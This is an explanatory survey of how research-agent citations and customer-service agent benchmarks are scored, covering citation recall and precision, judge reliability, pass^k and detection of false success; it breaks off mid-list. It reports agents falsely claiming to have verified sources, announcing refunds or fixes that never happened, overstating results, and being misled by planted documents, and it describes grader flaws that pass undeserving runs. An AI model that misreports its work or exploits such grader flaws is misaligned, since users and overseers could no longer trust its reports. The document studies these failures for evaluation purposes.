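*Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) introduced the usual way to score a whole report. Its benchmark, ALCE, measures *citation recall*, the share of sentences that their sources fully support, and *citation precision*, the share of citations that contribute to that support.

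citation recall = sentences fully supported by their cited sources / all sentences

citation precision = citations that count / all citations

For recall, the checker reads all of a sentence's cited sources together. A sentence with no citation scores zero. For precision, a citation counts only if its sentence has full support and the citation is not irrelevant. A citation is irrelevant if it doesn't support the sentence by itself and the other citations support the sentence without it.

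Here is a five-sentence report on Northway, with sources A to E:

| Sentence | Sources and what they contain | Full support? | Citations that count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Northway carries 20 kilograms free. | A: the free allowance and the fee | Yes | 1 of 1 |
| 2. It charges $4 per extra kilogram and flies to 30 cities. | A: the free allowance and the fee; B: the number of cities | Yes | 2 of 2 |
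| 3. It doubled the fee in March 2026. | C: the increase and its date; D: Northway's new planes | Yes | 1 of 2 |
| 4. Every rival charges less. | E: one rival's lower fee | No | 0 of 1 |
| 5. Complaints then rose. | None | No | None |

Three of the five sentences have full support, so citation recall is 60%. Four of the six citations count, so citation precision is 67%. Both citations in sentence 2 count because each supports a part of the sentence that the other does not. In sentence 3, D does not count because removing it would leave the sentence just as well supported.

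Source E contains some of the evidence for sentence 4, but it scores zero because the sentence as a whole lacks support. Other benchmarks score this case differently. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026) examines one that gives credit for partial support. Under that rule, E would count, and precision in the example would be five out of six, or 83%. Two published figures for "citation precision" may therefore not be comparable.

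High scores on both measures don't show that a report answers the question. Gao and colleagues used the top search result as the answer, with a citation to itself, and got almost perfect citation scores. A report can also leave out important facts or present only one side without lowering either score.

### Matching sentences to passages

A checker must first decide which citation belongs to which sentence. Suppose a paragraph has three factual sentences and one link at the end. Onweller and colleagues attach the link to all three, because models often use one reference for several related claims. If the agent meant the link only for the last sentence, the first two will probably fail for lack of support. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, attach the link only to the last sentence and treat the other two as uncited, which produces two false reports of missing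 citations if the agent meant the link for all three.

When a sentence cites several sources, ALCE joins them before judging the sentence, but *Cited but Not Verified* compares it with each page separately. Under separate comparison, sentence 2 about Northway would fail against A, which omits the cities, and against B, which omits the fee, even though the two together support the whole sentence. Such failures would make the published support figures too low, especially for reports that combine many pages.

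A checker can avoid this by splitting sentences into smaller claims, so that the fee and the number of cities each get their own verdict. The splitting program can also make mistakes. *GANDR* (2026), which audits legal answers this way, tested its checker on claims its own program had extracted, so the test couldn't reveal any claims the program had dropped.

Some programs also discard sentences that seem to contain no factual claim. Zhang and colleagues kept only 345 of the 792 sentences that Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote. The model often put its quotations directly into the text, so little of a sentence was left after the program removed the citation markers. A score based on the remaining sentences may cover less than half of the answer.

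Long pages are hard to check because the evidence may be anywhere. The main checker that Chaganti used compares the claim with one stretch of the source at a time and keeps the best score, so it may miss support for a claim that depends on two distant paragraphs. Onweller and colleagues gave the judge only 5,000 characters of each page to assess relevance, which could make a long page seem less relevant if it reaches the subject late.

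Tables cause trouble when a program converts a page to plain text. A row such as "Northway 20 4 30" gives the allowance, the fee and the number of cities, but only the column headings show which is which. If the conversion separates the headings from the row, a judge may find the number 4 but be unable to tell that it is the fee.

Paywalls often prevent the check. In a second set of 168,021 addresses, Rao and colleagues found that servers refused 6.6% to 17.0% of requests, depending on the model, and most of those pages belonged to academic publishers. An audit with an automated browser found that nearly all the refused pages were live. It would be unfair to count them as failures, but passing them would mean accepting claims that nobody has compared with the source. The benchmark that Hwang and colleagues examined can give half credit when only a source's title is available, although a title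 seldom contains the evidence for a specific claim.

Pages also change. If Northway raises its fee to $5 next month, its website will no longer support a sentence that was correct when the agent wrote it, so a checker should use the saved copy if there is one.

### What a quotation adds

Asking the agent to quote its evidence makes several of these problems easier to solve. A program can search the source for the quoted words, and a reader can compare a sentence with a short passage instead of a long page. Zhang and colleagues tested this on 222 invented clinical questions. Models read sections of four medical guidelines and had to attach an exact quotation to every claim.

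A program accepted a quotation if it matched the source character for character, apart from small differences in formatting or an ellipsis in the middle. A model judge then decided whether the quotations fully supported the claim.

| Model | Claims with an exact quotation | Claims the quotations fully supported |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 99.1% | 78.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% |
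| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% |

Claude Opus 5 never misquoted the guidelines, but its quotations usually supported only part of the claim. In one answer it wrote that a patient should take low-dose aspirin "started from 12 weeks' gestation" to reduce her risk of preeclampsia. The quotation supported the aspirin, the dose and the purpose, but didn't mention 12 weeks. A reader who checks only that the quotation is real would miss that it doesn't support the starting time, which a doctor would act on.

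Most of the missing evidence seems to have been in the guidelines. When the researchers had a model search the sections Opus 5 had read for passages supporting the rest of each claim, the share of claims with full support rose from 37.1% to 85.1%. The low score therefore mostly reflects quotations that were too short. The same model also judged support, so its errors affect both figures. The conditions were also favourable, because GPT-4o-mini wrote the questions from the same guidelines, which therefore contained the answers.

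An exact quotation can still be misleading. In the Northway example, a program will find "the fee will double to $4" in the article, although the full sentence limits the increase to flights to Canada. The judge in this study saw only the question, the claim and the quotations, so it would have accepted the sentence too. Short quotations make support easier to judge, but the judge can't see what the agent cut. The surrounding paragraph therefore needs a separate check, especially when the quotation contains an ellipsis or begins mid-sentence.

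### How often automatic checkers are wrong

Researchers usually measure a judge by comparing its verdicts with people's. Raw agreement can be misleading when most citations get the same verdict, so many report *Cohen's kappa*, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. In the test by Leung and colleagues, the published error rates imply that GPT-5.4-mini agreed with the correct labels 85.3% of the time. Chance would have produced 64.9% agreement because most of the citations were bad, so the model's kappa was 0.58.

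That test used a long report on 25 topics, with 624 pairs of a sentence and a cited page. About 60% of the claims contained deliberate errors, such as a changed date or reversed cause and effect. Six models proposed the labels and a person reviewed them all. Eight judges assessed the pairs, with kappas of 0.58 to 0.70 on support. The most expensive judge cost 49 times as much as the cheapest, but the differences in accuracy on support were too small to be statistically clear.

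The judges caught at least 86% of even the subtlest planted errors. Their more common mistake was rejecting good citations. GPT-5.4-mini rejected 18% of the citations that supported their sentences, and GPT-OSS-120B rejected 47%. Their other scores imply that GPT-5.4-mini accepted about 14% of the bad citations and GPT-OSS-120B about 2%.

Such differences can change a report's score substantially. With these error rates, a report in which 70% of citations support their sentences would score about 61% with GPT-5.4-mini as the judge and about 38% with GPT-OSS-120B. A third of the citations GPT-5.4-mini rejected would actually support their sentences, as would half of those GPT-OSS-120B rejected. *Cited but Not Verified* calibrated its judge by reviewing only 50 to 100 verdicts, so its absolute figures deserve similar caution. Its comparison between models is safer if the judge was equally strict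 with all of them.

Hwang and colleagues found that an AI judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was more lenient than human researchers. Fifteen researchers assessed 80 claims from real AI-written reports, and they agreed with the judge on whether a claim was fully supported 69% of the time. In 85% of the disagreements, the judge accepted a claim that the researcher rejected. Reports from one system, Elicit, confused the researchers, and excluding those reports raised agreement to 75%.

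The type of error may explain why one study found judges too strict and the other too lenient. Many planted errors contradict the source, as "finite" contradicts "infinite". Real sentences more often add a detail to something the source supports, like the 12 weeks in the aspirin example, and a judge can easily overlook the addition. The researchers in the second study were also told to accept a claim only if the sources supported every aspect of it. As with AI code reviewers, a test on planted errors may make a judge look better at catching errors than it is in ordinary use.

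People also differ in how strictly they judge whether a source supports a claim. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), judges agreed with one annotator on 80% to 90% of claims. GPT-5.2 flagged 12 claims that this annotator had accepted, apparently because it was stricter about overstatement.

Agreement was higher when the judge had less to read. For the clinical quotations, the judge's kappa was 0.86 with one annotator and 0.81 with the other, about the same as the 0.85 between the two annotators. Both annotators had co-written the study, which may have helped them apply its definitions consistently. For Chinese legal reports, *LegalCiteTrust* (2026) reports a similar kappa of 0.82 between a judge and an expert. It assesses whether a cited law or case exists, whether the report represents it faithfully, and whether it applies.

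Judges are less reliable at identifying what is wrong with a citation. *GANDR* sorts claims into four categories, and its verdict matched that of two law-trained annotators only 45.8% of the time (kappa 0.28), while the annotators agreed with each other 88.5% of the time. The tool and the annotators often agreed that a claim lacked enough support but categorized the fault differently.

Average scores can also hide many wrong verdicts. Chaganti ran two automatic checkers on 9,226 claims. They found support for 51% and 52% of the claims, but disagreed on about a quarter of them. *LLMpedia* (2026) found a similar pattern between an automated judge and human experts, where errors in opposite directions largely cancelled out. Such a checker may be good enough to compare two agents over thousands of claims, but someone about to rely on a single sentence still needs to read the cited passage.

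## Why well-cited sentences can make a wrong report

In February 2026, OpenAI advised developers to report scores on SWE-Bench Pro. It withdrew the advice after finding many broken tasks in the benchmark. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* dates the retraction to 8 July. Suppose that in August an agent writes in a guide to coding benchmarks that "OpenAI recommends SWE-Bench Pro" and cites the February post. The sentence is false, even though the link works and the post fully supports it.

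A judge that compares the sentence only with the February post will pass it, however carefully it reads. Only a search for later statements would find the retraction. Rewriting the sentence as "In February 2026, OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro" would make it true, but a developer who relied on it to choose a benchmark still wouldn't know that OpenAI had retracted the recommendation.

In *DREAM*, Ben Avraham, Li and colleagues (2026) use the term "Citation-Alignment Fallacy" for reports whose citations are accurate but whose claims are wrong or obsolete. They wrote 15 pairs of claims, one true and one false, and gave every claim a matching citation. They then replaced more and more of the true claims with false ones and scored each mixture with the citation check from *DeepResearch Bench* (2025), which compares each statement only with the page it cites. The score stayed the same even when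 every claim was false.

The experiment's design almost guaranteed this result, because every citation matched its claim. Ben Avraham and colleagues also scored the mixtures with their own factuality check, which ignores the citations and searches for outside evidence. Those scores fell as the share of false claims rose.

*CompareDR* (2026) records the two verdicts separately. A judge first decides whether the cited page supports the claim, and nobody may revise that verdict later. A second step uses outside evidence to classify the claim as supported, partly supported, contradicted or undecided. The sentence about SWE-Bench Pro would pass the first step and fail the second, so a developer would know to improve the agent's searching rather than its citations.

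### Seven faults and the checks that fit them

Suppose a traveller asks an agent which airline is cheapest for a trip with two heavy suitcases. The report recommends Northway, the invented airline, and every cited sentence matches its source. The report could still have any of these faults:

| Fault in the report | Check that fits | What the check needs |
|---|---|---|
| It omits Northway's extra fee for a second suitcase | List of required facts | Somebody who has researched the question separately |
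| It relies only on Northway's website | Search for contrary evidence | Search terms that don't assume the answer |
| It cites five articles that all copy one press release | Source-quality review | The full articles and where their facts came from |
| It gives last year's fee | Search for newer pages | Web access and the date on which the report must be correct |
| It infers from two fares that Northway is cheaper on every route | Tracing inferences to evidence | A record of the passages behind each claim |
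| It shows that Northway's bag fee is lowest, then concludes that the whole trip is cheapest | Review of the argument | An expert, or a model judge with specific questions about the reasoning |
| It compares fees for cabin bags | Comparison with the request | The traveller's own words and purpose |

Most of these checks require research beyond the report, so Ben Avraham and colleagues argue that an evaluator should have the same search tools as the agent it evaluates. They acknowledge that this makes checking slower and more expensive.

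In DREAM, an agent researches the question and turns the essential facts into yes-or-no checks on the report. For a report on TikTok's legal status in the US, one check was whether it gave the current deadline for a sale as 23 January 2026. An older set of criteria required only that the report give the deadline, so a report with last year's date could pass.

The researchers tested this on 20 fast-changing subjects. For each subject, they generated one report with information up to December 2025, and others that simulated knowledge ending in January 2025 and January 2024. The average score on required facts fell from 79 to 45 to 22 as the information got older. But DeepResearch Bench's comprehensiveness score was 50.0 for both the current reports and those with the January 2025 cutoff.

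The list of required facts can be incomplete. Human annotators rated DREAM's questions for relevance, clarity and whether a checker could verify them, but did not look for missing facts. The list also goes out of date, so a checker has to rebuild it for each new evaluation.

*DRBench Pro* (2026) avoids some of this uncertainty by building a research question from part of a knowledge graph, a network of linked facts. Each link becomes a hidden criterion, so the score can show which branches the report missed and how far it followed the others. This works for a benchmark, but a traveller's question doesn't come with a graph of everything the answer should include.

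### Sources that look stronger than they are

The reputation of a website or institution is only a rough guide to whether a particular claim is true. Reviewers often start with reputation when they judge sources, and Anthropic recommends confirming that an agent's sources are authoritative and not just the first ones it found.

In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) placed credible-looking documents with false conclusions among the sources available to research agents. When one such document was present, an average of 54.7% of reports adopted its false conclusion, compared with none when it was absent. The source's style and apparent authority affected how often this happened. Instructing agents to verify evidence, or having another agent check the finished report, reduced but did not eliminate the problem.

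Adding more false documents had little further effect, so one convincing source may be enough to mislead an agent. A reader may still find a conclusion more persuasive when the report cites five sources for it. Five independent tests of an airline's prices would be better evidence than one, but five articles repeating one press release add nothing to it, so a reviewer has to find out where each article got its facts.

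Agents may also misreport their own checking. The Decoder's *AI research agents would rather make up facts* describes a study in which researchers at the phone company Oppo examined about 1,000 reports. One agent listed 24 references and claimed to have verified them all, but several links were dead and others led to reviews instead of the original research. Gemini 2.5 Pro's research agent scored highest for report quality, although OpenAI's o3 agent had the most accurate citations.

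### DeepTRACE's two matrices

*DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Laban and colleagues, ICLR 2026) audited the answers of public search engines and research agents. It split each answer into statements and built two matrices, each with a row for every statement and a column for every source. The *citation matrix* marks which sources a statement cites. The *factual support matrix* marks every listed source that supports the statement, cited or not.

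If a statement cites source B but only source A supports it, the citation is wrong, even though the agent had found the evidence. If no source supports it, the agent either inferred it or added it from elsewhere. Comparing the matrices distinguishes these cases. DeepTRACE has eight measures, shown here with the paper's example of seven statements and five sources.

| Measure | What it counts | Example |
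|---|---|---|
| One-sided answer | Whether a debate answer lacks points for or against | No |
| Overconfident answer | Whether it is one-sided and written with the highest confidence | No |
| Relevant statements | Statements that help answer the question | 6 of 7 |
| Uncited sources | Listed sources that no statement cites | 0 of 5 |
| Unsupported statements | Relevant statements that no listed source supports | 1 of 6 |
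| Source necessity | Sources needed to support all the supported statements | 3 of 5 |
| Citation accuracy | Citations whose source supports the statement | 4 of 7 |
| Citation thoroughness | Supporting links between statements and sources that the answer cites | 4 of 10 |

Source necessity can penalise good research. If two newspapers independently confirm a fee, only one counts as necessary, so the second lowers the score just as a copied article would.

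The researchers asked 303 questions, including 168 about public debates, and recorded the systems' behaviour as of 27 August 2025. The table shows the results for five research agents.

| Agent | One-sided debate answers | Unsupported statements | Citation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Deep Research | 54.7% | 12.5% | 79.1% |
| YouChat Deep Research | 63.1% | 74.6% | 72.3% |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 63.1% | 97.5% | 58.0% |
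| Copilot Think Deeper | 94.8% | 90.2% | 62.1% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 80.1% | 53.6% | 50.3% |

GPT-5's agent had the best support and citation accuracy of the five agents, but more than half of its debate answers were one-sided. Many of the questions were leading, such as "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?", and a person who asks this may only want reasons on one side. But the agent also gave one-sided answers to opposite versions of the same debate, so the wording seems to have determined which evidence readers saw. The measure is also lenient, because a single opposing statement is enough for an answer not to count as one-sided.

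Some of the other figures are hard to reconcile. Perplexity's averages imply three or four accurate citations per answer, but only about one supported relevant statement in every six answers. This is possible only if nearly all the accurate citations belong to statements classed as irrelevant. For Gemini, the paper's text gives citation accuracy as 40.3% instead of 50.3%. The model judge's verdicts on support also correlated only moderately (0.62) with human labels on 100 checks. The large differences between agents are therefore more informative than the exact percentages.

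DeepTRACE doesn't assess whether an answer is correct. "OpenAI recommends SWE-Bench Pro" would count as supported in both matrices.

### Where errors enter a chain of agents

Many research systems consist of several agents. Searchers summarise web pages, researchers write notes from the summaries, and an orchestrator assembles the report. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* traces faulty sentences back through three such open-source systems.

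The method starts with a sentence that its citations don't support. A model judge extracts the passages that support the sentence from everything the orchestrator received. If these passages don't fully support it, the orchestrator has added something of its own, which the study calls a hallucination. If they do, the judge removes any passage without a citation and repeats the comparison. If the remaining passages don't fully support the sentence, the orchestrator relied on uncited material.

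The judge then checks whether the sentence has no citations, or too few to cover the passages it is based on. If the judge finds none of these four errors, it moves to the agent that wrote those passages and repeats the checks. It stops when it finds an error or reaches an original web page.

| System | Errors traced to the orchestrator | Errors traced to other agents | Hallucinations among all errors |
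|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Q | 84.7% | 15.2% | About 31% |
| MS-Agent | 52.6% | 47.4% | About 11% |
| TrajectoryKit | 100% | 0% | 95% |

AI-Q's researcher was less reliable than its orchestrator. It made mistakes in 71% of the sentences sampled from its work, compared with 31% for the orchestrator. The rates differ partly because the final report doesn't use everything in the researcher's notes, and partly because the method tests the orchestrator first and stops at the first error. A sentence that both agents got wrong therefore counts only against the orchestrator.

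The judge's categories matched those of human annotators on 76% of 50 sentences. The diagnosis also led to two easy fixes for AI-Q. One gave the orchestrator source extracts instead of the researcher's notes, and the other told it not to use uncited information. Each raised the share of fully supported sentences from about 64% to 70%, a modest gain on 50 questions with standard errors of three to four points.

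Tracing shows where an agent departed from what it read. If a search agent found OpenAI's February post but missed the July one, and the other agents passed on the February advice accurately, tracing would reveal no error.

### Following a conclusion back to its evidence

A trace lists an agent's searches and the pages it opened, but it may not show which passage led to which claim. In *From Fluent to Verifiable*, Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) propose storing these links in a *claim-level audit trail*, a graph that connects sources to reasoning steps and reasoning steps to claims. Each link has a type, such as "supports" or "contradicts".

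They define four measures for such a trail:

- *Provenance coverage* is the share of claims that a reader can follow all the way back to sources.
- *Provenance soundness* is the share of citations whose source supports the claim.
- *Contradiction transparency* is the share of conflicts between sources that the report discloses.
- *Audit effort* is the average time an expert needs to verify a claim.

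The third could help with one-sided reports, but somebody must first find the conflicts, and a conflict with a page the agent never retrieved won't appear in the graph. The reasoning steps also need checking, because if the agent writes them, they are another part of its report and may not describe how it reached the conclusion.

Rasheed and colleagues give an example from The AI Scientist, a system that runs experiments and writes papers. The goal in this example was to reduce the computing used to train a model while maintaining accuracy. Accuracy rose, but training used 23% more computing. The system's paper still claimed "improved training efficiency". A reviewer agent that compares the paper with the experiment's accuracy figures may find them consistent. It has to compare the conclusion with the original goal to see the mistake.

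Ben Avraham and colleagues tested a way to detect such failures. For each research question, an agent writes questions about the argument and a plan for checking the answers against outside sources. The researchers planted flaws, such as circular arguments, in fluent reports on ten subjects. The method's reasoning score fell by about 40% on average, compared with 9% for DeepResearch Bench's quality score, which was sometimes higher for the flawed report. But the test was small and used only planted flaws.

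### DRACO's expert criteria

*DRACO* (Zhong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents 100 research tasks with grading criteria that 26 experts, including doctors and lawyers, helped write. The tasks came from requests to Perplexity's research agent that had left users dissatisfied. For each task, one expert drafted a list of weighted criteria with an AI model's help, and a second expert reviewed it. The lists average 39 criteria. A model judge marks each criterion as met or unmet, and the score is the total weight of the criteria met, divided by the total positive weight. Criteria that describe faults have negative weights, which deduct as much as 500 points for dangerous medical advice.

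| System | Factual accuracy | Citation quality | Presentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity Deep Research (Claude Opus 4.6) | 67.9% | 64.6% | 90.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 with web search | 57.9% | 56.2% | 73.8% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 54.9% | 51.5% | 87.1% |
| OpenAI Deep Research (o3) | 51.4% | 45.8% | 63.2% |
| OpenAI Deep Research (o4-mini) | 39.7% | 42.5% | 58.1% |

Every system scored higher on presentation than on accuracy, by 32 points in Gemini's case, so a polished report is weak evidence that its contents are correct.

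"Factual accuracy" here mostly means including the right facts. Of the 20.5 accuracy criteria in an average task, 20.1 reward a fact the report should state and 0.4 penalise an error. A report could include every required fact and add a false one that no criterion covers without losing points. The citation criteria mainly concern whether the report cites primary documents, so 64.6% is not the share of sentences that are supported.

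The scores also depend on the judge. The top system scored 70.5% overall with Gemini 3 Pro as the judge, 75.5% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 50.4% with GPT-5.2, though the top four systems stayed in the same order. Perplexity built the benchmark and its own agent leads it, which is a reason for caution. However, the reviewers sent back any task on which that agent scored above 90%, which probably lowered its score.

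Anthropic points out that experts may disagree about whether a report is complete. DRACO reduced this problem by using a model to select tasks on which experts would probably agree. Its scores may therefore be less informative about questions where experts differ over what matters.

### What a correct short answer shows

BrowseComp, another benchmark for research agents, avoids disputes about completeness by asking for short answers that are hard to find but easy to check. One question in BrowseComp+, a related benchmark, gives clues about a literary work's protagonist and its author's family, and the grader only needs to check whether the agent answered "Rebecca".

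A citation is a poor substitute for that comparison. *From Crawled to Published* (2025) examined 63 failures by a web-search agent on BrowseComp+. The agent found no answer in 33 of them. In the other 30, it chose a candidate that fitted only some of the clues, and all 30 wrong answers cited at least one source. *K-BrowseComp* (2026) describes how this can happen. An agent commits to a candidate early, then searches for confirmation and treats the remaining clues as satisfied.

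A lucky guess is unlikely to match an unusual name, so a match is good evidence that the agent identified the right thing, but it may have done so from memory. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) found that four models mostly searched for their own guesses instead of following leads from the pages they found. When a search returned evidence for the correct answer, the models used it within the next three rounds less than a third of the time.

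A report can also give the right answer but misdescribe the research behind it. In a case from *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), an agent gave the correct title of an essay but wrongly claimed to have independently verified every clue. Many of the AI reviewers that read the trace reported no errors, apparently because the answer was correct. *SearchAtlas* (2026) also found that agents reached some correct answers through unsupported shortcuts and some wrong answers after well-organised searches.

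A benchmark's grader already has the answer, so poor research doesn't lower the grade for a correct one. A user who doesn't have the answer needs the evidence to tell a correct answer, such as "Rebecca", from a wrong one with a citation. In an open report, the user depends on that evidence for many claims. A high BrowseComp score suggests that an agent can find obscure facts, but it is much weaker evidence that the agent will look for a retraction or include the other side of a debate.

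## Checking the records a service agent leaves behind

A program can check whether a refund exists by looking it up, but it can't check that way whether a research report covers both sides of a debate. τ-bench (2024) and its successor τ²-Bench (2025) test customer service agents by comparing the database an agent leaves behind with the one it should have left.

### One refund, from request to verdict

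Suppose a customer of an online shop wants to return a $40 kettle and keep the $25 lamp from the same order. A test of this case needs a written policy, a set of tools, a starting database containing the order, and instructions for an AI model that plays the customer. The policy might allow returns within 30 days and require the agent to get the customer's agreement before it changes anything.

The author also writes a *reference solution*, the list of tool calls that a perfect agent would make. Here the only call that changes anything is a request to return the kettle and refund the customer's card.

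The agent sees the policy and the tools but not the reference solution. It asks the customer what is wrong, looks up the order and makes whatever changes it thinks are right. The grading program then runs the reference solution on a fresh copy of the starting database and compares the *hash* of the result with the hash of the agent's database. A hash is a short code calculated from the data, and the two hashes will almost certainly differ if any record differs. The program also searches the agent's messages for facts the customer needed, such as the number 40. A run passes only if both checks succeed.

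The table shows how six invented runs would fare.

| What the agent does | Database | "40" in a message | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns the kettle, with the refund to the card | Matches | Yes | Pass |
| Returns the kettle, with the refund to a gift card | Differs | Yes | Fail |
| Returns both the kettle and the lamp | Differs | Yes | Fail |
| Announces the refund but never requests the return | Differs | Yes | Fail |
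| Returns the kettle without asking the customer to confirm | Matches | Yes | Pass |
| Returns the kettle but promises the customer $400 | Matches | Yes | Pass |

Comparing whole databases tests both the postcondition and the frame condition for everything the database stores, and it lets the agent reach the right records by any route. But the last two runs pass when they should fail. In one, the agent skips the confirmation, which breaks the policy but doesn't change the records. In the other, the agent promises $400 and passes because the program finds "40" inside "400". *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (Chen, 2026) demonstrates this weakness in τ-bench's text search.

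*A Matter of TASTE* (Keren, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) notes that τ-bench can check what the agent said and which tools it called, but that the main score leaves these checks out in most tasks.

Under this method, mistakes in actions that change records are especially likely to make an agent fail. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) analysed τ-bench runs by three models and found that each additional deviation in such actions cut the odds of success by 55% to 92% on airline tasks and 87% to 96% on shop tasks. This is partly due to the scoring, since an unnecessary lookup doesn't alter the database.

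In τ²-Bench, Barres and colleagues grade the telephone tasks only by whether certain conditions hold at the end, such as whether the customer's phone has service. This confirms the repair but is less likely than a comparison of the whole database to catch unwanted changes, such as a change to the customer's plan.

The simulated customer can cause wrong verdicts too. If the model playing the customer departs from its instructions and asks to return the lamp as well, an agent that complies will leave the database in the wrong state. Barres and colleagues measured an error rate of 40% for the simulated shop customers, including 12% with critical errors. The rates were 16% and 6% for the telephone customers, whose tools and recorded phone settings limit what they can do.

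### Grading a run on every requirement

*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) presents Thinkingbox, a larger benchmark built on the same idea. Its 507 tasks cover online shopping, travel bookings, car insurance, and internal support at a bank and a consulting firm. In one task, an employee asks to enrol in the onboarding courses they haven't yet taken. The agent must add only the missing courses and leave the support ticket open until the employee finishes them. The grading program checks for the new courses, duplicate enrolments, and a ticket closed too early.

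Each task has its own list of m checks. A check c gives 1 if the run meets its requirement and 0 if it doesn't, and the verdict V on the run is their product:

V = c₁ × c₂ × … × cₘ

A single zero makes the product zero, so the run passes only if every check passes. An agent that met each of eight requirements 95% of the time, independently, would pass only 66% of its runs.

The checks cover the final records. They also cover the agent's last message in only 30 of the tasks, for example to see whether it gave a required disclosure. In the other 477 tasks, an agent can update the records correctly, tell the customer something false and still pass.

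### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Li and colleagues ran each model 20 times on every task, restoring the database before each run so that one attempt couldn't affect the next. Repeated runs allow two measures of success. *pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, and *pass^k* is the chance that all k succeed, so the two are equal when k = 1.

Anthropic gives the example of an agent that succeeds on 75% of its runs. The chance that three runs all succeed (pass^3) is 0.75³, or about 42%. The chance that at least one of the three succeeds (pass@3) is 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%. As the number of runs k grows, pass^k approaches zero and pass@k approaches 100%.

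Pass@k measures how likely an agent is to get a task right at least once in k attempts. This is useful for a coding team that can run several attempts, test them all and keep one. But someone has to be able to tell which attempt worked, which is also the difficulty with retrying until a check passes.

pass^k measures whether an agent would help all k customers who brought it the same problem. This suits customer service better than counting the best of several attempts, because a shop can't process a customer's refund several times and keep only the best result. A failed attempt may also have changed records that someone then has to repair.

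Claude Opus 5 passed 66.5% of its single runs on Thinkingbox, the highest share of any model tested, and passed all twenty runs on 47.5% of the tasks. If every task had been equally hard for the model, it would have passed all twenty runs on only about 0.03% of them (0.665²⁰), so it must handle nearly half of the tasks very consistently. On the rest, it passed about 36% of runs on average.

Qwen3.8-27B, a much smaller model that anyone can download, passed 51.7% of single runs. It succeeded at least once on 89.4% of the tasks but passed all twenty runs on only 10.9%. On nearly four-fifths of the tasks, it sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed, in about equal measure. Someone who saw one successful run of each model on the same task would have little idea how much they differ.

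Twenty successes out of twenty don't prove that an agent is reliable on a task. An agent with a true success rate of 95% would pass all twenty about 36% of the time, and a company that used it for 10,000 such requests a year would have about 500 failures.

Success on one kind of work also poorly predicts success on another. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 68.6% of Thinkingbox's shopping runs but only 8.3% of its car insurance runs. Sierra, the maker of τ-bench, added banking tasks in March 2026. GPT-5.2 passed 25.5% of them on the first try and 9.3% on four tries in a row, while leading models at the time routinely passed over 80% of the airline, shop and telephone tasks.

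Keren and colleagues made harder versions of those three older sets, with vaguer, less cooperative customers and decoys in the database, such as a fully booked flight on the right route. Gemini 3 Flash scored between 82% and 94% on the originals, but between 28% and 61% on the harder versions. As with contaminated coding benchmarks, a company that takes p from a public score may overestimate it for its own work.

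### Announcing work that never happened

Li and colleagues attribute about 80% of failed runs, averaged across models, to trouble with tools. An agent might not recover from an error message or a failed lookup. Some agents carried on as if a failed action had worked, so the customer hears that the problem is solved.

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) uses the term *false success* for runs in which the agent says it has finished but the records show that it hasn't. Advani collected 9,876 runs by eight models from the public τ²-Bench leaderboard. Of the 1,730 runs that failed, 36% ended in false success. In another 44%, the agent admitted that it couldn't finish or passed the customer to a person, and the rest were unclear.

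Agents claimed success in 45% of their failed runs on airline tasks and 47% on shop tasks. If they also claimed success in every successful run, about 12% of their success claims on those tasks were false. The share of failed runs with a false claim ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which often argued in its written reasoning that an action must have worked instead of checking whether it had.

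On telephone tasks the figure was only 3%, possibly because a customer whose phone still has no signal can say so. But this is based on 15 cases in one set of tasks, and Advani doesn't claim to have shown the cause.

A run labelled "false success" may not contain a false statement. Advani's program applied the label to a failed run if its last message contained a phrase such as "successfully" or "has been cancelled" and no admission of failure. People who reviewed 200 of the labels agreed with 91.5% of them. But if an agent sends a refund to the wrong card and writes "Your refund has been processed", the sentence is true even though the task failed. If the expected record is wrong, the agent may have done exactly what it said.

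### Catching false success without the answer

Advani then tested whether false success could be detected from the trace alone. Five models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, judged the traces using several prompts. Advani also trained simple statistical programs on the words in the conversations.

Advani compared the detectors using AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen false success gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen real success. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. The best judge reached 0.64. A word-based detector reached 0.83 on tasks it hadn't seen in training.

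The judges seem to have relied on confident language. They rated runs where the agent admitted failure as much more likely to be failures than runs where it falsely claimed success. Giving them the full task specification didn't help. The judges were older models, and a current one might do better.

Advani also compared the two methods when people review only the most suspicious 10% of runs. The detector caught 72% of the false successes and the best judge caught 13%. This comparison understates the judge's relative performance, because the published rates imply that false successes were about 7% of the runs in the detector's test but about 45% in the judge's. Reviewing a tenth of the judge's runs could have caught at most about 22% of them. The detector still has the higher AUROC, which isn't affected by this difference.

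Half the runs the detector flagged were false alarms. The detector also learned the vocabulary of a particular business, so its AUROC fell to between 0.66 and 0.70 when Advani trained it on airline conversations and tested it on shop conversations, or the reverse. Advani recommends using such detectors to choose runs for human review, and comparing the trace directly with the records when the stakes are high.

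A shop can check what its agent tells a live customer against the order records, even without a reference solution. If the agent announces a $40 refund, a program can look for it on that order. This catches a missing refund, but not a real one that the policy didn't allow or the customer didn't want.

### A grader that compared the answer with itself

Chen's audit found that τ-bench's record check can pass an agent that has done nothing. The fault lies in the order of the grading steps:

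1. The program calculates the hash of the database the agent left.
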